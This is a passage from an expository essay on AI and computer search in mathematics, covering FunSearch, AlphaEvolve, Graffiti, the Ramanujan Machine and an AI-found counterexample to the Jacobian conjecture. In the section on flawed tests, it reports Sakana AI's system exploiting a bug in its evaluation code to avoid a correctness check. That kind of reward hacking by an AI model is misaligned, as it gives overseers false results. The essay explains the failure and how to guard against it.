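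That slightly understates what people contributed. Somebody had to see that a good ranking could produce a large cap set, which reduced the problem to writing one short function. But Duede is right that nobody needed to know what a good ranking would look like. The people who set up the search understood the question and had an idea of the form of the answer, much as Cole knew the form of his factors.

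FunSearch produces programs that people can read. The researchers noticed that a program for a related problem treated certain groups of digits interchangeably. They restricted the next search to sets with this symmetry and found larger ones. The pattern would have been much harder to notice in a bare list of strings.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works similarly but can rewrite whole programs of several hundred lines. One of its first results was about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The usual method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are themselves 2 × 2 matrices, so using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method for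 complex numbers that takes 48. (Some older methods need no more than that, but they stop working when the entries are themselves matrices, so nobody can apply them repeatedly to larger ones.)

The new method is essentially a table of 2,304 coefficients that specify which entries to add together before each of the 48 multiplications and how to combine the products afterwards. Anyone with a computer can confirm that it works by checking 4,096 equations. But like Cole's factors, the table doesn't explain the result. It doesn't show why 48 multiplications are enough, or whether 47 would be.

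Tao and the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano, with two colleagues at DeepMind, then tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but his team, who were not experts in many of the fields, usually needed only a day or two. They also noticed that the system did better when their instructions included encouragement such as "You can do this", but they do not know why.

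People learned more from a result that five other mathematicians published in January 2026. The mathematicians were studying the orderings of a pack of n cards. Certain swaps of two cards lead "up" from one ordering to another, and the orderings between two given ones form an *interval*. They wanted intervals with a large d-invariant, a number that roughly measures how complicated an interval is. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of code.

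At first the mathematicians could not see what the code was doing. One of them, Jordan Ellenberg, who had also worked on FunSearch, realised that the code shrinks to about five lines when the number of cards is a power of 2. They analysed this short version by hand and found that the intervals it produces are enormous hypercubes, or higher-dimensional cubes, which nobody had asked the system to look for. Geordie Williamson, another member of the team, said that the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose".

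The mathematicians understood AlphaEvolve's answer only after studying it, and they could do so because it was a short rule that covers every power of 2. The table for multiplying matrices covers a single case and gives mathematicians much less to reason from. But Thompson's circuit was also small, with 32 working cells, and detailed study did not explain its central mechanism. His search could use any physical property of the chip, including ones nobody had described, while a Python program can only do what its instructions specify.

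### Flawed tests and missing ones

A search keeps whatever gets the highest score, even if the score is wrong. While designing his test, Thompson noticed that circuits connecting the input directly to the output got a positive score, because of small differences in how his equipment measured the two tones. These circuits were useless, but any slight change to them lowered the score, so the search would have stayed with them. He had to recalibrate the test so that they scored zero.

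The same thing could easily happen with cap sets. The rule only forbids three *different* strings from adding up to zero. Suppose an evaluator checks this correctly but measures the size of a cap set by counting the entries in a list. A program that lists the same string a million times then passes the check and scores a million. This requires no intent to cheat or knowledge that a test exists. A search that tries a million programs will tend to find such mistakes in the evaluator, because they are often easier to find than a real improvement.

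In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI reported that an evolutionary system based on language models had made some programs for graphics chips many times faster. Outsiders who tried the programs found that some did not have the reported speedup. The company then acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that, in some cases, let it avoid the check for correct results.

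The best protection is a separate check of the final result, which is easy for the 512 strings. For any two strings, only one possible third string would bring the total to zero, so a checker can go through all 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third string is never in the set. This check requires no knowledge of FunSearch, and a mistake in FunSearch's evaluator would not affect it. Nobody can check Thompson's circuit as conclusively, because that would mean testing it on every chip and at every temperature where someone might use it.

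Many problems have no suitable test. A proof checker can recognise a correct proof, but it normally gives no credit for one that is nearly right, so by itself it is little help to a search. Finding a larger cap set also doesn't show how much larger one could be. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to n = 6. FunSearch showed that 512 strings are possible for n = 8, but ruling out 513 would require a proof.

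## Machine-made conjectures that outrun their makers

A checker can go through all 512 of FunSearch's strings and determine whether they form a cap set. A *conjecture*, a statement proposed as true without a proof, usually covers infinitely many cases, so no program can test them all. But proposing one can be easy. A program can generate statements about a stock of examples, discard every statement that an example refutes, and print the rest. Some of those will be true, and producing them requires no explanation of why they are true.

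Far too many statements survive. Davila (2024), in *Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti*, writes that the logician Hao Wang already had this problem in the late 1950s, when his Program II produced a flood of logical formulas and he had no good way to find the interesting ones.

### Graffiti

In 1984 Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, wrote a program called Graffiti that dealt with the flood better. It worked mainly on *graphs*, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. It stored a collection of graphs and, for each one, the values of many *invariants*, numbers that depend only on which vertices have an edge between them. *Adaptive Monte Carlo Search for Conjecture Refutation in Graph Theory* (2023) describes the inequalities Graffiti tried, such as I ≤ J, I ≤ J + K and I + J ≤ K + L, where each letter is an invariant or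 the number 1. An inequality became a candidate conjecture if no stored graph violated it.

Fajtlowicz then added a filter, the *Dalmatian heuristic*. In his description, quoted in Davila's *The Optimist* (2024), the program rejects a candidate as "non-informative" unless some stored graph shows that the candidate does not follow from earlier conjectures. When the program accepts a conjecture, it also removes older ones that have become redundant.

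Davila provides a table of nine small graphs that is enough to show how this works. Let n be the number of vertices and δ the smallest number of edges at any vertex. The independence number α is the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. The matching number μ is the largest number of edges that have no endpoints in common. Suppose the program is looking for upper limits on α:

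- α ≤ n − μ holds for all nine graphs, and the two sides are equal for six of them. The program keeps it.
- α ≤ n − δ also holds for all nine. It gives the exact value for a triangle, where the first limit is too high, so the program keeps it too.
- α ≤ n − 1 holds for all nine, but it never gives a lower limit than the second conjecture. The program rejects it.

Both surviving conjectures are true of every graph, and a person can see why. The second holds because any vertex in the independent set has at least δ neighbours, all outside the set. The program only compares columns of numbers, without any such reasoning.

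TxGraffiti, a successor that Davila has developed since 2016, found a less obvious rule: α ≤ μ whenever every vertex has the same number of edges. Call that number r. Any k vertices in an independent set have rk edges in total, all leading out of the set, and each vertex outside can receive at most r of these. So the k vertices have at least k neighbours. By a theorem that Philip Hall proved in 1935, each vertex in the set can therefore be paired with a different neighbour, and the pairs form a matching. The rule can fail when one vertex has many more edges than the others, as the centre of a star does, because that vertex can receive all the edges leaving the set.

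### The conjectures that mathematicians took up

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning generated conjectures with TxGraffiti* (2024) credits Graffiti as the first program whose conjectures led to published mathematical research. Paul Erdős was among those who responded to the early conjectures. Perhaps the best known, which Fan Chung proved in 1988, is that the average distance between two vertices in a connected graph never exceeds the graph's independence number.

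Graffiti also conjectured, as C. van Nuffelen had in 1976, that if neighbouring vertices of a graph must have different colours, the number of colours needed is never more than the *rank* of the table of 0s and 1s that records which vertices have an edge between them. In 1989 Noga Alon and Paul Seymour disproved this with a graph that needs 32 colours although its table has rank 29. The conjecture was still worth having, because the question of how far the number of colours can exceed the rank turned out to be closely related to a major problem in computer science, about how much information two computers must exchange to work out an answer together.

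Using these programs well depends largely on choosing the right graphs. TxGraffiti stores a few hundred, including counterexamples to earlier conjectures and graphs for which a known limit is exact. Davila also found that inequalities with many terms were less useful to experts, even when they fitted the stored graphs more closely, because they were harder to interpret and suggested no proof. The website therefore shows mostly simple inequalities.

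### The Ramanujan Machine

Gal Raayoni and colleagues at the Technion in Israel applied a similar idea to constants such as e and π. They posted *The Ramanujan Machine* (2019) online and published a version in *Nature* in 2021. One of their methods works roughly like this:

1. List simple expressions that contain the constant, such as (1 + e)/(2 − e), and compute each to a modest number of digits.
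2. Do the same for a large number of continued fractions, which are fractions nested inside fractions, with entries that follow a simple rule.
3. Look for a value that occurs in both lists.
4. Recompute each match to many more digits and report those that still agree.

The last step removes accidental matches by comparing more digits. A million expressions and a million continued fractions make 10^12 pairs, so about a hundred would agree to ten digits by chance. At fifty digits, the expected number of chance agreements is about 10^(−38).

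One of the formulas is

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …)))

Anyone can test the continued fraction for e by cutting it short. Stopping at 4 gives 3 − 1/4 = 2.75, and stopping at 5 gives about 2.72222. Stopping at 6 takes three steps, working from the inside out, with 5 − 3/6 = 4.5, then 4 − 2/4.5 ≈ 3.55556, then 3 − 1/3.55556 ≈ 2.71875. Stopping at 7 gives about 2.71833, and e is about 2.71828.

These numbers suggest that the formula is right but not why. The reason is that stopping at 6 gives exactly

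1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 + 1/96

The first five terms are the start of the standard series for e, in which each denominator is the next factorial. The last term is 1/(4 × 24). A short induction proves that stopping the fraction at N + 2 gives the series up to 1/N! plus an extra 1/(N × N!). The extra term shrinks to zero as N grows, so the fraction approaches e.

### Nothing new?

People proved the project's first batch of conjectures within months, but the publicity annoyed some mathematicians. In *Opinion 180*, Zeilberger (2021) defended the project against complaints that it was an "intellectual fraud", that it contained "nothing new", and that its formulas followed from Gauss and Euler and gave no insight. In *Ramanujan Machine*, an online exchange between users of Lean (Selsam and Commelin, 2021), Johan Commelin found the work interesting but thought that its authors had overhyped it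 and so harmed the reputation of AI in mathematics.

Zeilberger replied that it was impressive for a machine with no prior knowledge to rediscover what had taken Euler and Gauss some effort. He also pointed out that one critic had needed fairly sophisticated analysis to prove a formula marked as unproved. That is a fair answer to the charge that everything was trivial, but not to the charge that the machine could not distinguish old formulas from new ones. The project's website, Ramanujan Machine, credits one formula to two contributors, John Dalbec and Shahar Gottlieb, in March 2021, and records that the project found an equivalent in the appendix of a textbook a month later.

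Later work showed that many of the formulas had a common explanation. Brier, Naccache and Yifrach-Stav (2022), in *A Note on the Ramanujan Machine*, start from almost any two functions and build a continued fraction that reduces to an ordinary infinite sum, much as the one for e does. This method explains many of the project's conjectures, though not all, and produces infinitely many more. Yamamoto (2024), in *Proof and generalization of conjectures of Ramanujan Machine*, proved 38 of the conjectures while at a high school in Tokyo. For 31 of them he needed only one general formula with three adjustable numbers.

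So the critics were partly right. A formula is worth less if anyone can generate endless others like it, and the program had reported a single fact as 31 separate coincidences. But its list led Yamamoto to look for the general formula, and he supplied the missing understanding.

### A knot's signature

In 2021 a team from DeepMind and several universities used a neural network to look for an unknown connection between a knot's *signature* and the geometry of the space around it. Mathematicians think of a knot as a closed loop of string. Its signature is a whole number that topologists can calculate from a drawing of the knot. For most knots, the space around the loop has a natural geometry, called hyperbolic, with a definite volume and other measurements.

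They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. It did much better than chance, which suggested a connection but did not show what it was. They then used *attribution*, which measures how much the prediction changes when each input changes slightly. Most of the effect came from the shape of the *cusp*, the region close to the string. Two complex numbers, the longitudinal translation λ and the meridional translation μ, describe this shape.

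The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the *natural slope*, which is the real part of λ/μ. It was roughly twice the signature. They conjectured that the difference between the slope and twice the signature was at most a fixed multiple of the volume plus a constant. This held for several large collections of knots, but they then constructed knots that violated it. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) proves a corrected version, in which the difference is at most a constant times the volume divided by the cube of the *injectivity radius*. This radius is small when the space contains a very short closed path, so the limit is looser for the knots that violated the original conjecture.

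The network found evidence of a connection, and the attribution showed where to look. People defined the slope, stated the conjecture, found that it was false and repaired it. They might never have looked at that ratio without the machine, but it would be misleading to say that a machine discovered the theorem.

### Murmurations

The next example came from people trying to find out how a program got its answers right. An *elliptic curve* is an equation such as y² = x³ − x + 1. For each prime p, one can count the solutions using only remainders on division by p. There are usually about p of them, and a_p is the amount by which the count falls short of p. The curve's *rank* measures how many independent solutions it has in ordinary fractions, and a curve of rank 0 has only finitely many such solutions. Computing the rank can be very hard, but machine-learning programs turned out to predict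 it well from the values of a_p.

Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov wanted to know why. In 2022 they reported averaging a_p over thousands of curves of the same rank and similar *conductor*, a number that reflects how complicated a curve is. The averages rose and fell in regular waves as p increased, and the waves for ranks 0 and 1 roughly mirrored each other. Mathematicians had expected the averages to depend on the rank, but they had not expected the waves. The team called the pattern *murmurations*, after the shapes that flocks of starlings make.

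In 2023 Nina Zubrilina proved an exact formula for similar waves in a larger family, the modular forms, which includes elliptic curves. But elliptic curves are such a small part of that family that an average over all of it reveals little about them. In 2025 Will Sawin and Andrew Sutherland conjectured the first explicit formula for elliptic curves themselves, listing them by the size of their coefficients instead of by conductor. They supported the conjecture with a theorem about a related average and a large computation. Mathematicians soon understood why such waves occur, but proving it for the curves in the original picture was harder.

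### What agreement with the numbers proves

The Mertens conjecture shows how little a long run of successes can prove. It concerns a total, M(n), taken over the whole numbers from 1 to n. The total leaves out numbers such as 4 and 12, which are divisible by a square larger than 1. Each of the others adds 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. (The number 1 has none, so it counts as even.) For n = 10, the numbers 1, 6 and 10 each add 1, and 2, 3, 5 and 7 each subtract 1, so M(10) = −1.

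Franz Mertens worked out these totals up to 10,000 and conjectured in 1897 that M(n) lies between −√n and √n for every n greater than 1. A proof would also have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele showed in 1985 that the conjecture is false, although computers have since found that it holds for every n up to 10^16.

They did so without finding a counterexample. M(n)/√n behaves like a sum of infinitely many waves, one for each pair of zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The waves usually mostly cancel out, but Odlyzko and te Riele showed that somewhere enough of the peaks must line up to push the sum above 1.06. This seems to happen only at enormous values of n. The first 10^16 cases are therefore not a fair sample, because n is still too small for enough peaks to line up.

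The same is true of Graffiti's graphs and of the first conjecture about knots. A formula for e is in a better position, because it is a single claim that every further digit tests. But the estimate of chance agreement assumes that the two sides of the formula are unrelated. The number e^(π√163) agrees with the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 to about thirty digits but is not equal to it, and number theory explains why it comes so close. Such agreement is a sign that two numbers are related, but they may not be equal.

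### Recent systems

Programs that pose conjectures have multiplied since, and *AutoGraphForge* (2026) continues Graffiti's line of work in graph theory. More significantly, AI systems can now often prove what other programs propose. Quanta Magazine reports that algorithms sometimes formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with minimal human intervention. Geordie Williamson told the magazine that an experiment that once took him two weeks now takes twenty minutes, though most such experiments still fail.

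The Technion group tested this in the summer of 2026 with the Ramanujan Challenge, a set of ten formulas for mathematical constants. Most came from a program that explores *conservative matrix fields*, structures that each contain many related formulas. The group had unpublished proofs of eight, and the other two were open conjectures. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports 228 submissions, most or all of which used AI. Entrants produced a complete Lean proof of one open conjecture but only partial solutions to the other. One successful entrant, who had no higher education in mathematics, found a simpler proof of one formula than the organisers had.

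A program can find a formula, an AI model can write a proof and Lean can check it, all without anyone knowing why the formula holds. Conservative matrix fields can improve machine-made conjectures, because a single structure that produces many formulas also partly explains them. The Ramanujan Machine group has used this approach to connect formulas for π that different people found over the centuries, though the American Technion Society's *Technion’s Ramanujan Machine Group Presents Deep Connections Between Different Mathematical Formulas* acknowledges that no single theory yet explains them all.

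### Which conjectures matter

A program can make true conjectures by comparing numbers, but the numbers alone don't show which conjectures are important. Some continued fractions matter because they can be used to prove that a number is irrational. Suppose a number x is equal to a fraction a/b. Any other fraction p/q differs from x by a whole number divided by bq, so the error is at least 1/(bq), and the error multiplied by q is at least 1/b. If a sequence of fractions p/q approaches x without ever reaching it, and the error multiplied by q shrinks to zero, then x is irrational.

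The formula for e passes this test. Stopping at 4 gives 11/4, and its error times 4 is about 0.127. Stopping at 6 gives 261/96, with a product of about 0.045, and the products keep shrinking. Euler had already proved in 1737 that e is irrational. But Roger Apéry's famous proof of 1979 did the same for

ζ(3) = 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + 1/4³ + …

and used a continued fraction that Yamamoto quotes, with entries that follow simple polynomial rules like those of the Ramanujan Machine. In a list of matching digits, it would look no more important than its neighbours.

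A program could easily measure how fast each fraction converges and list the fastest first. Once people notice a reason for valuing a conjecture, they can turn it into a filter like this, as Fajtlowicz did with redundancy. The filter then finds more conjectures that are valuable for the same reason. It would not have picked out the natural slope, which mattered because it connected two parts of knot theory, or the false conjecture about colours and rank, which mattered because of a problem in another field.

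To recognise cases like these, a producer would need to know what people have already proved, or it will keep offering formulas that are already in textbook appendices. It would also have to detect when 31 of its conjectures are really one, and work out what would follow if a conjecture were true. These abilities are close to those that make up grasp. A producer therefore seems able to state an important truth without understanding it, but not to tell reliably that it is important without understanding a good deal about the surrounding mathematics.

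A language model trained on centuries of mathematics might learn to predict which statements mathematicians will like. Its predictions could be good without much understanding, as long as new mathematics resembles the old. A harder test would be a conjecture that nobody likes at first but that turns out to matter. Tests of AI on research mathematics have mostly required proofs instead, because nobody has a concrete proposal for measuring whether a conjecture is interesting.

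## A counterexample anyone can check: the Jacobian conjecture

A single example can refute a conjecture about infinitely many cases, and in July 2026 an AI model found one for the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The example is three lines long, and a reader can check its most surprising property in a few minutes with school algebra. Mathematicians confirmed it overnight, before most of them had any idea why it worked, and within four days they could explain most of it.

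### The conjecture

A *polynomial map* turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. For example, one sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²). It is reversible, because subtracting x² from the second number restores the original pair. Squaring a single number is not reversible, since 3 and −3 both go to 9. The derivative, 2x, is zero at 0, and squaring is not reversible near that point because x and −x have the same square, however close they are to 0.

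For maps in several variables, the *Jacobian determinant* takes the place of the derivative. It combines the rates at which each output changes with each input, and the map is reversible near a point exactly when the determinant there is not zero. The Jacobian conjecture was that if a polynomial map in complex variables is reversible near every point, then it is reversible everywhere and its inverse is also a polynomial map. A polynomial that is never zero on the complex numbers must be constant, so mathematicians usually state the conjecture for maps whose determinant is a nonzero constant.

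Other functions can break this rule. The derivative of e^x is never zero, yet e^0 and e^(2πi) are both 1. The conjecture was that polynomials can't behave like this. That is true with one variable, because a polynomial with a nonzero constant derivative is a sloped straight line.

According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Ludwig Kraus proposed a version of the conjecture in 1884 and Ott-Heinrich Keller gave it its current form in 1939. Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that the conjecture had been proved for polynomials of degree at most 2 in any number of variables, and for two variables up to degree 100.

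### Three points with one destination

On 19 July 2026, the day of the football World Cup final, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted on X: "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false". He thanked his friend Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for asking about the problem, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for working during the match. The post gave a map that sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

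f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

At the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y is zero, so f₁ = −1/4 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.

For (1, −3/2, 13/2), first work out that xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then

f₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

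f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), can be checked without new arithmetic. Changing the signs of both x and y leaves f₁ unchanged and changes the signs of f₂ and f₃, which are zero here. So all three points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), and the map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that one point back to all three.

The last step is to check that the determinant is constant. Close to the origin, only the simplest terms matter, and the map is roughly (z, y, 2x). This swaps two axes and doubles one of them, so the determinant is −2. Elsewhere the calculation has many more terms, but the extra terms cancel and the determinant is still −2. A computer algebra program can confirm this at once.

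In *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that someone had already checked the result in Lean by the time he woke the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently verified it in Isabelle, another proof assistant, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They also proved that the conjecture fails for any larger number of variables, because adding variables that the map leaves unchanged doesn't change the determinant.

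### Why it looked like a miracle

The polynomials have degree up to 7, so their derivatives have degree up to 6. The determinant multiplies three derivatives together, so it could have degree 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out that all but one of these have to vanish, giving 1,329 conditions. The three polynomials together have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. He concludes that nobody was likely to find such a map by brute force.

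The three components actually have degrees 7, 6 and 4, which lowers the numbers to 679 conditions and 239 coefficients, but there are still far too many conditions. Yet plenty of ordinary reversible maps satisfy them all. For example, the map that sends (x, y, z) to (x + y⁷, y, z) has determinant 1 for an obvious reason. The count therefore rules out choosing coefficients at random, but a search that builds in the right structure could be much shorter, which leaves the question of where that structure came from.

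### How the model found it

Very little is known about how Alpöge found the counterexample with Claude. He did not answer Fortune's request for comment, and Anthropic did not publish the model's reasoning with the counterexample. Van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had arrived at the map, except that he had used Claude.

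SonOfLilit, a user of the forum Hacker News, tried to reconstruct the missing reasoning in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*. One copy of Fable was given the answer and wrote hints, and a second copy tried to reach the answer from the hints alone. If the second copy failed, the first added more hints; if it succeeded easily, the first removed some. The final hints included looking for a three-to-one map in three variables and building it from two simpler functions whose determinants cancel. This shows that the model can reach the answer with hints from a copy that has the answer, but the original reasoning may have been quite different.

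Anthropic released Claude's explanation of how it arrived at a later result about the Riemann zeta function. It released nothing comparable for the Jacobian map, so people can't tell how much Claude knew about why its formula would work, and they had to find the reasons themselves.

### Tangent lines

The first explanations came within days. On 20 July, the day after Alpöge's post, A. Gallagher produced an infinite family of similar maps. On 23 July David Speyer described the geometry behind them, which Gao calls "strikingly classical".

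It starts with a curve and its tangent lines. From a point outside a parabola, one can draw two lines that touch the parabola. For the curve behind Alpöge's map, whose points are (4w − 3w², w² − w³), the number is usually three, provided that complex solutions count. Now take a map that starts from two numbers, w and γ. It goes to the point of the curve labelled w, moves along the tangent line there by an amount γ, and returns the point (X, Y) where it ends up:

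X = 4w − 3w² + 2γ and Y = w² − w³ + γw

Speyer called this a *tangent sweep*. It is three-to-one, because a typical point lies on three tangent lines. Its determinant is 2γ, which is zero only on the curve, where two of the tangent lines merge.

So the sweep merges points, as a counterexample should, but its determinant is not constant. A third variable makes it possible to cancel the γ. Each of the following steps multiplies the determinant by a factor:

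1. Start from (x, y, z), keep x, and calculate γ = 2 − 3xy − x²z and u = 1 + xy. The factor is x³.
2. Replace u by w = γu. The factor is γ.
3. Apply the sweep to γ and w, and replace x by C = γx. The factor is 2γ².
4. Divide X by C and Y by C². The factor is 1/C³, or 1/(γ³x³).

The product of these factors is 2. Alpöge's map lists the same three outputs in the opposite order, which changes the sign to −2. The 1,329 conditions hold because the powers of x and γ cancel.

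Dividing by C and C² would normally leave fractions instead of polynomials. Both divisions come out exactly only if the curve and the numbers in step 1 satisfy a few conditions. Meeting them takes some algebra, but Gallagher's family satisfies them for curves of every higher degree.

The tangent lines also show how a map can be reversible near every point and still send different points to the same target. A constant determinant prevents starting points from colliding, but they can still move off to infinity. For example, three starting points lead to the target (0.00005, 1, 1), with x close to 2, 99 and −101. As the target's first coordinate shrinks to zero, two of the tangent lines approach each other and γ approaches zero for both. Since x = C/γ, their starting points move off to infinity in opposite directions, and the target (0, 1, 1) has only one starting point left, (2, −1/2, 9/8).

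### Tao's surface in five dimensions

Tao published his own explanation on 21 July, as an exercise in digestion. He wanted to use little algebraic geometry and to leave as few miracles as possible. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* replaces the formula with something familiar, the multiplication of two polynomials:

(at + b)(ct² + dt + e)

The product is a cubic, and most cubics split into such factors in three different ways. For instance, t³ − t equals t(t² − 1), (t − 1)(t² + t) and (t + 1)(t² − t). Different choices of the five numbers a, b, c, d and e can therefore give the same cubic, even if we ignore the trivial freedom to double one factor and halve the other.

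Near any given factorisation, though, the process is reversible as long as the two factors have no root in common. A small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor. Tao enforced this, and removed the freedom to rescale, by requiring

a²e − abd + b²c = 1

The left-hand side, called the *resultant*, is zero when the factors share a root. He then kept only those products in which the coefficient of t² is 1, which adds the condition

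ad + bc = 1

Two conditions on five numbers leave a three-dimensional surface in five-dimensional space. Multiplication maps each point of this surface to the remaining three coefficients of the cubic, and this map has both properties a counterexample needs. It remains to show that the surface is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, so that three freely chosen numbers can label its points by polynomial formulas.

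There is no obvious reason it should be. If a is not zero, the two conditions determine d and e, and a, b and c are free. If a is zero, the conditions become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b = c = 1 and leave d and e free, so this slice of the surface is a flat plane like all the others. Tao calls this the key miracle. Two equations of these degrees could have had up to six solutions, and more than one would have split the slice into separate pieces. He then found explicit coordinates for the whole surface, and they reproduce the original map after trivial changes of variable.

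In this version, it is no longer surprising that the map sends different points to the same point, or that it is reversible near each of them. Only one fact about two short equations remains surprising. Anyone can verify it, but Tao wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

### Finding the map without AI

Van den Essen's paper of September 2026 deals with how someone could have thought of the map, rather than why it works. It began with a remark by a former student, Stefan Maubach. The third component of the map factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z). No component of a reversible polynomial map can factor into two non-constant polynomials. If one did, composing it with the inverse map would express a single variable as a product of two non-constant polynomials, which is impossible. So anyone who knows that the determinant is constant can see from the third component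 alone that the conjecture is false.

This suggested starting with a component that factors and looking for two others that make the determinant constant. Van den Essen chose x + x²y + x³z, made the other two components as simple as he could, and set the unwanted coefficients of the determinant to zero. Because he made the simplest choice at each step, only three unknown numbers remained, and one of them solved 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0. The result was Alpöge's map again, apart from rescaling.

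The derivation uses only mathematics that was available in 1985. But van den Essen took its starting point from the answer, and he admits he would once have thought it too much to hope that such a simple one could work. With the right first guess, the search is small enough to do by hand, so the model may have found the map without doing anything superhuman, by trying an approach that specialists had thought hopeless.

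### What people did with the explanation

Mathew told Fortune on 21 July that one can check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University more harshly compared the counterexample to a stone tablet from Moses with the news that cancer was curable but no explanation of how. Both complaints were fair at the time, though an explanation came sooner than they might have expected.

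People could soon extend and adapt the map, as understanding is supposed to allow. Gao extended the tangent sweep to more variables and found examples in four and five dimensions that are not just the old map with extra coordinates added. Huq-Kuruvilla (2026), in *An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture*, adapted the map to number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the original fails because −2 equals zero.

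Not all of the new work needed an explanation. The Gaussian Moments Conjecture implies the Jacobian conjecture, so it had to be false as well. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that ChatGPT produced a counterexample with four variables after a user told it the news and asked whether a small one might exist. Claude then found one with three. Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics and is cited in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), counted tens of sequel papers within a week, many of them written with AI.

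AI also helped mathematicians understand the counterexample. Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm calculations, and Gao credits Claude with help on proofs and writing, though the main idea was his own.

The two-variable case is still open. The new method does not settle it because the sweep already uses two variables and cancelling the γ takes a third. Van den Essen's starting point fails too, because its two-variable version, x + x²y, has degree 3, and a 1955 theorem excludes any counterexample in which one component has prime degree. Some other construction might still work in two variables.

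### How quickly people understood other results

In August 2026 Faulhuber, Petersen, van Velthoven and Voigtlaender refuted the Heil–Ramanathan–Topiwala (HRT) conjecture. It concerns several copies of a signal of finite energy, each with a different shift in time and frequency. The conjecture was that these copies, multiplied by any constants that are not all zero, never add up to zero. The counterexample is a signal with twelve shifted copies that add up to zero when multiplied by suitable constants.

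AI helped devise the initial strategy for this proof, but the four mathematicians wrote out the final argument by hand and included a readable overview, so part of the digestion was done before anyone else saw the result. Tao's *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (2026) adds that the counterexample lies just outside the cases where the conjecture had already been proved. One theorem shows that the conjecture holds if all the shifts belong to a regular grid, and in the counterexample all but one do. Another shows that it holds for signals that die away extremely fast, and this signal dies away a little more slowly than that. Such theorems make a counterexample less mysterious because they show how little room was left for one.

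Mathematicians accepted another result from the same month on different grounds. An internal Claude model found that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, roughly a consistent system of complex coordinates, answering a question that goes back to Heinz Hopf. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) attributes the result's acceptance to Claude's also having translated the whole proof into Lean. The Lean translation is a good reason to believe the theorem, but it doesn't provide the kind of story Mathew wanted.

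Two results from November 2026 are proofs in complexity theory. One is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which the startup Physical Superintelligence produced with an AI system. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer usually can't get by with exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reported that month that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. A long proof written by a machine therefore doesn't have to stay obscure for years.

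The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI released later in the month, are harder to compare. The theorem concerns the *permanent* of a table of numbers, which is the determinant with all its minus signs turned into plus signs. For a 2 × 2 table, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of a large table can be calculated quickly, but the theorem rules out any comparably fast formula for the permanent. Both proofs have Lean versions, but these were less than two weeks old at the start of December, and nobody can test a statement about every possible formula by trying three points. Readers could study the three short polynomials of the Jacobian map, whereas the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that same month was released only as computer code.

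## A proof released only as computer code: the Riemann hypothesis

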